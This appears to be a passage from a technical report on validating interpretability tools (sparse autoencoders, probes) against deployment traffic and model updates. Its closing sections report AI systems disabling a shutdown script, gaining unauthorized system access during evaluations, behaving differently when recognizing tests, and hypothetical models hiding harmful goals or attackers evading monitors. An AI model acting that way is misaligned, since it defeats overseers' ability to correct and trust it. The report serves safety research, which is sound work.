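where s_ic is the score on token i of conversation c, and s̄ is the average over all tokens. The inner sum adds up a conversation's deviations before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. If one user or code repository supplies many conversations, the team should treat all of them as one cluster.

Ratios such as loss recovered are easier to handle with a bootstrap. The team draws whole conversations at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the score varies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* resamples whole articles in this way. If a stratum has only a handful of conversations, neither method is reliable, and the report should give the individual scores.

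When comparing two SAEs, a team should run both on the same conversations and analyze the difference in their scores on each conversation, as Miller recommends for language models. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with using independent samples of the same size.

### Mistakes in comparing strata

Two strata can have very different loss recovered even if substituting the SAE's reconstructions raises cross-entropy equally in both. Suppose the rise is 0.6 in each, but zeroing the activations raises cross-entropy by 10 in one and by 1.5 in the other. Loss recovered is then 94% in the first and 60% in the second. The 60% for template tokens in the first example could therefore come from serious reconstruction errors or from a small rise from zeroing. Reporting the rise in cross-entropy from reconstruction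 as well distinguishes the two. Loss recovered can also be negative, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains as a reconstruction that does more harm than zeros.

Wu and colleagues found this problem in individual prompts. They measured unfaithfulness as the distance of a circuit's normalized score from the ideal value of 1. Most prompts of one kind were close to zero on this measure, but one was about 20. The worst results usually occurred on prompts where the full model barely distinguished between the right and wrong verbs, so the normalized score's denominator was near zero. The unnormalized difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

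Some text is also harder to reconstruct than other text, so a team could compare its dictionary's score on a stratum with the score of a dictionary trained on that stratum. In the refusal experiment, the Pile SAE's explained variance on conversations was about 93% of the conversation SAE's. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes a similar adjustment. It uses SAEs to predict neighboring passages as well as to reconstruct their input, and it scores each SAE relative to a reference predictor for the same task.

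When an SAE reconstructs one kind of traffic poorly, a team can also check whether the reconstructed activation vectors are merely too small in magnitude. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs for single domains, measures this shrinkage with the rescaling factor that minimizes reconstruction error. If rescaling removes most of the error, the SAE probably has the right directions and only needs their strengths adjusted.

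Reconstruction in a stratum can also improve while normalized comprehensiveness (nComp) falls, as happened when Lim and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 Small's transcoder on hallucination prompts. Even two intervention scores can move in opposite directions. For Pythia-1.4B on financial filings, finetuning raised nComp from 0.828 to 0.860 but lowered a related score, which averages the results of removing different numbers of latents, from 0.725 to 0.684. Whether the transcoder had improved depended on how many latents the researchers removed, so the report should include that number.

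Intervention scores can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four circuit-finding methods on 14 tasks and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on held-out tests. In one group of such pairs, its performance was lower by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

With many strata, some will look bad by chance. If an SAE is equally accurate in 40 strata and their scores are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one score will fall outside its 95% interval around the true score. The lowest score will typically be about 2.2 standard errors too low, which is more than 4 points if the standard error is 2 points. A simple correction for 40 comparisons widens each interval from ±1.96 to about ±3.2 standard errors. Scoring the worst stratum again on new conversations is better, because the new estimate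 doesn't include the chance error that made the stratum stand out.

### A certificate for SAE faithfulness

Error bars usually rely on approximations. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that holds for any finite sample under stated assumptions. They substitute an SAE's reconstructions into a model at one layer and use the results to bound the original model's loss:

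```
R(M) ≤ R_proxy + ε + Δ · η
       + Δ · ( 2·√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + √(ln(6/δ)/2N) )
```

R(M) is the original model's average loss in bits over the whole distribution. The next three quantities come from N test sequences:

- R_proxy is the loss with the reconstructions substituted, using only latents that fired on a separate calibration sample.
- ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions.
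- η is the share of test inputs that need a latent outside the calibration set.

Δ is the range of possible losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and the researchers set δ to 0.05. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 sequences, it comes to

```
6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits
```

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the bound informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. This standard is easy to meet, since Llama's own loss was about 5.3 bits. SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all met it with 2,000 to 5,008 sequences, even under a stricter version that allows for every possible calibration set of the same size.

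The proof assumes that the test sequences are independent draws from one distribution and that the team fixes the model, SAE and calibration set beforehand. It also requires a bounded loss, so the researchers averaged the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Their main tests all used 32-token sequences of English web text.

The certificate bounds the model's loss, which measures faithfulness only indirectly. The term ε is more useful. By the same reasoning, the average difference in loss at layer 30 is at most about 1.15 bits, with 95% confidence. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also say that the certificate doesn't show whether individual latents have a clear meaning.

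Results for Llama varied greatly by layer. At layer 4, the reconstructions raised the loss from 5.3 to 15.7 bits, and the most likely next token stayed the same only 0.8% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. For the four earliest layers tested, no amount of data could make the certificate informative. However, the test kept only 64 active latents per token, while the Llama SAEs were trained to use 192, so part of the damage may come from this mismatch.

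In another test, at layer 30, the researchers excluded the latents that had fired fewer than 50 times on 2.24 million calibration tokens, which made up about 14% of the dictionary. About 89% of test inputs had used at least one of these latents, yet the average loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. An SAE could therefore lose its latents for rare concepts without a visible change in average loss.

The certificate is an average over its test distribution. It remained informative when the researchers replaced 15% of tokens at random, but not when all the tokens were random, and they had to remeasure its terms in each case. A team could compute a certificate for each stratum, using one sequence per conversation to keep the draws independent. But with 1,000 conversations in a stratum, the statistical margin alone would be about 2.4 bits for Llama. A bootstrap interval for the rise in cross-entropy would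 usually be more useful, although it lacks the same guarantee.

### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for the first example, with further invented details.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and model | SAE version 3, layer 16; model and chat template versions |
| Data source | Chats from users who allow training; staff coding runs |
| Dates | November 1–14, 2026 |
| Strata | Message text, tool outputs, tool calls, template tokens; defined before scoring |
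| Weights | 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% of deployment tokens |
| Sample sizes | 100,000 tokens per stratum, from 2,000 conversations in all |
| Excluded tokens | Padding and start-of-text tokens |
| Overall score | 95.5% loss recovered |
| Worst stratum | Template tokens: 60%, with an interval of 54% to 66% corrected for four comparisons |
| Not measured | Business customers; contexts above 100,000 tokens |

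A second table should give each stratum's number of conversations, rise in cross-entropy, loss recovered, explained variance (measured around the stratum's own mean) and at least one intervention score, all with uncertainty intervals. Current releases report much less, although McDougall and colleagues give separate scores for each location in the model. The fraction of variance unexplained was similar across locations, but SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised cross-entropy more than those on sublayers.

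These measurements take little computation. If the 2,000 conversations average 5,000 tokens, the three passes needed for loss recovered process 30 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about 20 minutes on a GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second. Substituting reconstructions in one stratum at a time requires four more passes, which bring the total to about 47 minutes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar times of 2 to 28 minutes per model for evaluations that included substituting reconstructions.

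The statistics also take little work. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that compares language models using clustered and paired intervals. A team could adapt it to scores from interpretability tools. Most of the work is getting permission to use the traffic, checking the classifiers that label domain and suspected misuse, and finding enough conversations for the rare strata. If 1 conversation in 1,000 belongs to a stratum, a random sample would need about 200,000 conversations to include 200 from it.

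## Rechecking tools when traffic or the model changes

A score from the first two weeks of November applies to the traffic, product and model of those two weeks. All three change, often at the same time, and each change can damage a different part of a tool. The activation at a token can be written as

```
x = h(W, c, u)
```

where W is the model's weights, c is what the product adds (system prompt, tool descriptions and template), and u is the rest of the conversation.

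| What changes | Example | Parts of a tool most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| u: users bring new tasks | Chemists start uploading lab protocols | Coverage of the dictionary; probe thresholds |
| c: the product changes | A new tool-call format | Anything that reads template positions; probe thresholds |
| W: the developer updates the weights | Another round of fine-tuning | Latent and probe directions; latent labels; verbalizers |

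If only u changes, the same conversation still produces the same activations, so old labels stay correct for old text. Problems arise with concepts that used to be too rare to get a latent. If c changes, the same user message produces different activations because different tokens precede it. If W changes, even the same full sequence of tokens produces different activations.

### Dictionaries on updated weights

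Early results on weight changes were encouraging. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and tested each on the other model. The base SAE preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own SAE did. The swap failed on Gemma v1 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much. The main tests used The Pile and excluded activations with extreme norms. These were under 1% of the total, but the swapped SAEs reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread. In Mistral's chat version, nearly half of these activations were at newlines, which many chat templates contain.

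Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to use an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the chat version. On OpenWebText, the SAE's reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. Farrell et al. concluded that the SAE transfers, but they tested it only on web text, so they could detect the effect of the new weights but not of a change in the kind of text.

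In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then tested them after changing first the input text and then the model weights. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's weights added another 2% to 3%. The text therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the increase, and a test on web text alone would miss that part. FVU rose little at either step for the Qwen models, probably because their pretraining data already included many conversations. Galichin and colleagues did not report the chat models' FVU on web text, so we can't tell from their results whether the new weights raise FVU more on conversations than on web text.

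Even where reconstruction remained accurate, the two models activated different latents. On web tokens whose activations differed substantially between the models, only 10% to 50% of the active latents were the same. For Gemma 2 2B, the 64 latents that fired most selectively on harmful instructions in the base model and the corresponding 64 in the chat model had only five in common. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. An auditor who had used the base model to choose which harm-related latents to monitor would have chosen mostly the wrong ones for the chat model. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, because the base model's prompts ended in a plain newline and the chat model's in a template.

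Yeo and colleagues found another failure that the usual scores don't detect. They trained five of Gemma's base SAEs further on conversations, and the cross-entropy scores barely changed. But after passing through the SAE, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity with the original of 0.86 for the base SAEs and 0.98 for the chat-trained ones. In terms of squared length, the base SAEs lost about 26% of the direction and the chat-trained ones 4%.

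Whether an SAE still works after instruction tuning can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that SAEs trained on the base model worked on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest.

### Probes and steering vectors on updated weights

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The 2,520 tests covered four tasks, six layers and twelve updates. Quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Light fine-tuning with added low-rank matrices (LoRA) did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. But the 1,680 fine-tuning tests come from only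 eight training runs, so these rates could differ a good deal with other fine-tuning data.

The damage also depended on the task. The table gives results over all updates.

| Probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
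| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC barely changed, but at a strict threshold the probe now misses many more cases, which a team that tracked only AUROC would not notice. Retraining probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there in a different direction. In a follow-up, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

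Heavy fine-tuning sometimes harms a probe less than light fine-tuning does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and reused them on chat versions and on versions fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and similar-sounding safe ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples about refusal, and ordinary XSTest probes lost 8.1 points. It is therefore not safe to judge a probe by the amount of training or the angle of rotation without testing it.

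The position a probe reads may explain some of the disagreement. Tsatsos used prompts without a template, while Duan read the last token of a formatted prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how chat training changes models' judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models with intermediate checkpoints, Laubrock copied internal states from one checkpoint to another. From the middle layers on, the change in judgment transferred only with states at positions after the text. A probe on the text itself could therefore look stable even if the model began using the same information differently.

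A team can also move probes to an unrelated model. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabeled sentences through both models, fitted a rotation between their activations, and applied it to the probe. For properties of the input, such as whether a prompt is unsafe, the simplest probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three of four main tasks, and 86% on the fourth. But the AUROC of a probe for sycophancy, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, fell from 0.82 to 0.62. After a model update, a team can keep its labels for unsafe prompts, but it has to collect sycophancy labels again because they depend on how the model responds.

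Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change behavior, seem to transfer less well than probes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in instruction-tuned and math versions of models, then applied them to the base models. In the reported cases, the transferred vectors produced 28% to 74% of the gain from vectors trained on the base model itself.

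### Frozen and recent test sets

To find out which change damaged an interpretability tool, a team needs both a frozen test set, which stays the same across releases, and a rolling one, which it refills with recent traffic. In the hypothetical example below, a developer releases a new model and a new tool-call format while users are taking up new tasks.

| Run | Weights | Product format | Conversations | FVU |
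|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Frozen | 0.20 |
| 2 | Old | Old | Recent | 0.23 |
| 3 | Old | New | Frozen | 0.21 |
| 4 | New | Old | Frozen | 0.22 |
| 5 | New | New | Recent | 0.31 |

Runs 2, 3 and 4 each change one thing from run 1. New traffic adds 0.03, the new format 0.01 and the new weights 0.02. These add up to 0.06, but the total increase is 0.11, so the other 0.05 appears only when the changes occur together. For example, the new model may handle the new tasks in a way the old model never did. If the team used only the frozen set, it would see a harmless-looking rise from 0.20 to 0.22. If it used only recent traffic, it would see a rise to 0.31 but could not tell why.

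*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar design for probes. It scores one frozen probe on several fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a plain prompt and three system-prompt settings.

The frozen conversations contain the old model's replies, which the new model might never write. Keeping those replies isolates the effect of the changed weights. The team should also have the new model write its own replies to the same prompts, because that text is closer to what the tool will process after the release.

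### A revalidation routine

1. Before the first release, store the frozen set as messages, not tokens, so that software can apply any template. Include ordinary conversations from each stratum and test cases with known answers for rare risks.
2. Every week, draw a recent sample from the same strata.
3. For each stratum, measure reconstruction error, each latent's firing rate and the second-moment matrix of the activations.
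4. Compare the results with alarm thresholds.
5. After an alarm, and before every release, do the five runs.
6. Repair the part that failed, and test the repair on conversations that played no role in it.

The frozen set can hold only data that the team may keep for years, which excludes most business traffic. It also goes out of date. When replacing the set, the team should score both the old and new versions once on the same model to link the old results to the new ones.

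The relative shift in the second-moment matrix M, which the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer also uses, is

```
shift = ‖M_recent − M_frozen‖_F / ‖M_frozen‖_F
```

In the toy model from the first section, M is 35% for the shift from web text to conversations, and it would still be 35% after the decoder refit that improved the score without adding a latent for the third coordinate. M can therefore reveal a change that reconstruction error no longer shows. But M also changes when a well-covered topic becomes more popular, and Lim and colleagues' related gap poorly predicted which text a dictionary handles badly, so a large shift is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove damage.

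### Setting the thresholds

Alarm thresholds should be based on normal variation. A team can take several weeks with no known changes, compute each statistic between pairs of them, and set the threshold near the top of that range. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) does this for a panel of language models that adversaries may infiltrate. Its measure of drift was 0.033 between two clean half-periods. When a tenth of the data came from after a change, the measure was barely higher, at 0.036. When a fifth did, it was 0.074, more than twice the clean value. A change can therefore go undetected until enough of the window comes from after it.

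The weekly comparison should always include the frozen set, because comparing each week only with the week before would miss slow drift. Checking three statistics in each of four strata every week makes 624 checks a year, so thresholds with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about six false alarms a year.

Firing rates need stricter limits because there are so many latents. In a dictionary of 32,768, about 88 would differ by more than three standard errors by chance. Reducing that to one requires a limit of about 4.2 standard errors. Rare latents are nearly impossible to track this way. A latent that fires once in 33,000 tokens will fire about three times on average in a sample of 100,000, and six times would not be surprising.

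The pattern of results suggests what to repair:

| Pattern | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises on recent traffic, old model | New tasks | Train on more of the affected stratum |
| Error rises on frozen conversations in the new format | Product change | Train on the new format; check probe positions |
| Error rises on frozen conversations, new weights | Model update | Adapt or fine-tune the dictionary |
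| Error is steady, but different latents fire on frozen text | Latents have changed their role | Relabel those latents |
| AUROC is steady, but false alarms rise | Scores have shifted | Reset the threshold |

Resetting a threshold requires harmless traffic from the setting where the tool will be used. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. On XSTest's safe prompts, the false-alarm rate was 31%, and even a probe trained on the target model reached 27%.

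### Sparse autoencoders as drift alarms

An SAE can also score single inputs for how unusual they are. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine two signs of unfamiliar input, poor reconstruction and latents that rarely fire:

```
F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ_i z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)
```

Here, s is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data, z_i is the strength of latent i, and p_i is the fraction of training examples on which it fires. A latent with p = 0.1 adds 2.2 per unit of strength, and one with p = 0.0001 adds 9.2.

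Suresh and colleagues report that putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more SAE latents for a small model trained on children's stories without typos. They also report that successful jailbreaks produce unusual activations in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. They use only SAEs with an L1 penalty, because a TopK SAE always activates the same number of latents.

The alarm responds to anything the SAE's training data lacked, including harmless differences such as careless typing. If the SAE was trained on web text, the alarm might flag most conversations. A weight update also changes s and p, so the team has to recompute both on the frozen set before attributing a change to the traffic. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that Llama models' representations become sparser as reasoning tasks move further from familiar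 data. An alarm should therefore respond to unusually low scores as well as high ones.

The most thorough test of such a detector used images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on each of several layers of an image classifier. Their method, SAID, compares an image's latents with the average latents for the class the classifier predicts. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, SAID on a vision transformer missed an average of 26% of images with unfamiliar content, fewer than any of the seven other methods. On the hardest dataset, whose images most resemble the normal ones, it missed 84%. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, so a version for text would have to compare each input with something else, such as the average for its stratum.

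Such a detector is too imprecise to judge single requests, since it would falsely flag 50,000 of every million normal ones. The share of requests it flags is more useful. Suppose a text detector worked as well as SAID, and a new task made up 10% of traffic. The share flagged would rise from 5% to 11.9% if the task were of average difficulty, and to 6.1% if it were as hard as the hardest image dataset. In a sample of 10,000 independent conversations, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so even the smaller rise would be obvious. But if only one request in 1,000 were new, the share would rise by at most 0.1 points.

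### Failures that leave reconstruction error unchanged

A missing latent for a rare concept barely changes reconstruction error, just as it barely changes average loss. If the activations' variance is 100 and the dictionary misses a component of length 10 on one token in 10,000, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises by only about 0.0001. Reconstruction error also stays low when latents change roles, as in Galichin and colleagues' work, or when later layers use the same information differently, as in Laubrock's work.

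The known-answer cases in the frozen set are meant to catch these failures. With each model release, a team can repeat two tests from the refusal experiment. The first measures how closely the SAE reproduces the new model's refusal direction, and the second checks whether removing each refusal latent's direction still suppresses refusals. If removing a latent's direction no longer has an effect, its label is out of date, regardless of the reconstruction error.

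Teams can also track how far a model has moved along directions for known traits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier monitor of this kind that separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, even on three held-out kinds of data. The monitor detected the change at about the same point in training as tests of the model's responses did, so it gave little advance warning.

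### Cost per release and late labels

The five runs take under two hours on one GPU, at about 20 minutes each for 2,000 conversations and a model with 8 billion parameters. Repairing a dictionary can also take little compute. Kissane and colleagues adapted their base SAE to Mistral's chat version with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training one from scratch, and got similar reconstruction scores. But they trained and tested on The Pile, and did not check whether the latents were as easy to interpret. For developers switching to a larger model, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) found that starting from a smaller model's SAE can halve the compute needed to train the new one. A newly trained dictionary needs new labels, though, since many of its latents would differ even if only the random seed had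 changed.

Human labels take longer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests alarms that combine a few human labels with another model's judgments. In its experiment, a question-answering model's error rate exceeded the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm went off at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the method it was meant to improve on.

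Rare risks make the delay worse. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers label 500 random conversations a day, they need about 200 days to find 100 harmful examples. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. A team can label properties of the input in advance and reuse those labels for every release. To label behavior, it can run the new model on a fixed set of prompts before release and label those responses first. Duan found that information available before an update helps predict which probes will fail, so reviewers can start with the probes predicted to fail.

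## What a score on sampled traffic can support in a safety claim

Even a team that rechecks its tools on schedule tests them only on samples. If a monitor fails on 0.1% of test conversations, the team still has to assume something about how much deployment differs from the test before calling the monitor reliable in deployment.

As with synthetic and real data, the failure rates on the test and deployment distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance (TV). If TV is 5%, then 95% of deployment traffic has a counterpart in the test distribution and 5% doesn't. With a test failure rate of 0.1%, the deployment failure rate is zero in the best case. In the worst case, the tool fails on all of the unmatched 5% and all of the test failures also occur in deployment, so the rate is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%, or 51 times the test result.

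Halving the test failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers this limit only from 5.1% to 5.05%. To guarantee a deployment failure rate below 0.2% with the original test rate, the team would need to know that TV is under 0.1%.

A team doesn't need the bound for anything it can measure directly in deployment. It can compute reconstruction error without labels and count false alarms by reviewing alerts. But a harmful conversation that the monitor misses produces no alert to review, so claims about misses depend most on how closely the test matches deployment.

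### Why the distance is hard to estimate for text

A direct estimate of TV would compare how often each possible text occurs in the two distributions. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token messages. Almost every long conversation occurs only once, so two samples from the same distribution would share almost no conversations, and the estimated TV would be close to 100%. The number of samples needed for a good estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts.

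A realism classifier avoids this problem, but it can only give a lower bound on TV, and a safety claim needs an upper bound. The test also takes a lot of data when TV is small. If TV is 0.1%, even the best possible classifier would need about 4 million held-out examples for its accuracy to be two standard errors above chance.

Small differences also add up over an agent run. If a real tool has a 1% chance at each of 40 steps of returning something its simulated version never would, 33% of real runs contain at least one such output. The total variation distance between real and simulated runs is then at least 33%.

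Strata help with part of the problem. In the earlier example of a sample divided equally among four strata, the distance between the sample's shares and deployment's is 45%, and reweighting removes it. What remains is the difference within each stratum:

```
failure rate in deployment ≤ Σ_s w_s · (f_s + TV_s)
```

Here w_s is the stratum's share of deployment, f_s is the tool's failure rate on the stratum in the test, and TV_s is the distance between test and deployment traffic within the stratum. A team that reports only Σ w_s · f_s assumes that the tool fails equally often on tested and untested traffic in the same stratum. That may be reasonable for short chats about cooking but is much harder to defend for coding runs on private software. The team should state the assumption as part of its claim.

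### Rare failures

Even if the test and deployment distributions are identical, a finite sample can miss rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If 3,000 samples contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which still allows for about 100,000 failures over 100 million interactions. Lowering that limit to ten failures would take 30 million samples with no failures. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles.

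A 0.1% failure rate may mean very little for a monitor. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a failure rate of 0.1%. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three harmful ones. Even if the monitor catches all three, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 63%.

Some serious incidents are far rarer than this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth was found later, in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed.

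Anthropic then searched about 481 million internal transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A random sample of 3,000 from the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of the four. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so targeting that partner's evaluations would have helped far more than taking a larger random sample.

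Finding all four known incidents is also only weak evidence that the search would find others. If the four incidents were independent tests of the search, finding them all would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. But they had a common cause, and Anthropic already knew about them when it broadened the search, so the rate for other kinds of incident could be even lower.

### Attackers and unusual situations

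A random sample shows how often a tool fails on what users happen to write, but not how often it will fail when someone is trying to defeat it. Suppose one ordinary message in a billion would get past a monitor. Sampling will almost certainly miss that message, but an attacker who finds it can send it many times. The failure rate then depends on how hard attackers try, and traffic measured before the release can't include their response to the tool.

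A model that behaves differently in unusual situations raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the main risk from such context-dependent misbehavior as rare harmful actions triggered by contexts that also happen to offer a good opportunity for harm. It expects such coincidences to be "rare, but possible". It also considers a model with harmful goals that avoids doing anything noticeable for months because it can't risk being caught. In that case, a clean deployment record would not be enough to show that the model is safe. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 because they had limited ability to act covertly, but ordinary traffic doesn't test that ability.

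Tests can also give false reassurance when a model recognizes them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests. When researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognizing evaluations, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention may have had side effects, so 8% isn't an estimate of the rate in deployment. But more tests of the original kind would not have revealed the problem, because the model would have recognized those too.

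Oversampling hard cases fills some of these gaps. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent harmful test cases, its miss rate on such cases is below 1% with 95% confidence. If one interaction in 1,000 is harmful, 100 million interactions include 100,000 harmful ones, and the monitor would miss at most about 1,000 of them. For this estimate, the team has to know the share of harmful traffic, and the test cases have to resemble the real ones.

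The miss rate on hard cases may overstate the miss rate in deployment, where many cases may be easier. It also doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in the test. For example, some Gemini probe designs that worked on long prompts still missed many attacks rewritten as stories. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends regularly asking what a test would miss and trying the tool on a different distribution.

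### Whether typical-case evidence is enough

Researchers who accept typical-case evidence want a tool to work on most of the inputs they study, and they check important results in other ways. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes roughly this view. They write that near-complete reverse engineering of networks still seems far out of reach, and that the approximation error of dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". They also doubt that reconstruction scores are a good measure of usefulness, since nobody knows how low the error must be for a given purpose. They would rather judge a tool by whether it helps with a concrete task.

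In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that the model was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The researchers could test the idea they got from the reasoning text, so the text didn't have to be reliable in general. They conclude that every method can mislead, including those that read activations, and that rigor comes from trying to disprove an explanation and combining several kinds of evidence.

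The argument for worst-case evidence concerns claims that nothing bad is happening. If a developer deploys a model because its monitor would catch a catastrophic action, a single miss could cause a catastrophe. An average over ordinary traffic gives almost no weight to the few situations where such an action is possible, and an attacker or a misaligned model may choose exactly those situations. On this view, the developer has to show that the tool works on the hardest inputs anyone can find. Nobody can test every input to a large language model, so in practice people who want to find failures have to search for a long time with ample resources. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched.

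Each position seems right about a different use. An auditor can check a suspicious finding, but can't check a clean result in the same way, so its value depends entirely on how often the tool misses things. In the reward-bias audit, agents with a natural language autoencoder uncovered the hidden motive in at most 15% of runs. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a motive, and that the method gives no false positives. At a 15% success rate, one run that finds nothing lowers that probability only to 8.6%. At a 90% success rate, it would lower it to 1.1%. A clean result from the autoencoder would therefore be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive, even though the tool was clearly useful for finding one.

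### How developers and evaluators word their claims

Developers have mostly used interpretability as supporting evidence. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their verbalizer's findings as case studies, confirmed by other methods. The *Alignment Risk Update* first presents arguments about recent models' behavior and abilities, then says that Anthropic is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" on those models. Another Anthropic risk report calls its interpretability work "exploratory" and lists it as one of several reasons to think the model could not undermine its alignment assessment.

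The *Alignment Risk Update* also calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet rates its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model is more capable than its predecessors and works more autonomously, so a rare failure could do more damage. The risk that depends on a tool's miss rate can therefore grow even if the miss rate stays the same or falls.

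Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims, none of which mentions interpretability. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations. Four weaker claims, each graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", support it. They concern experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, the models' actual training, and the alignment assessment.

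Combining evidence this way is reasonable if the four lines of evidence can fail independently. If each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81, but if all four shared a weakness, the true factor could be closer to three. One of the report's stated limitations is that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one line at once.

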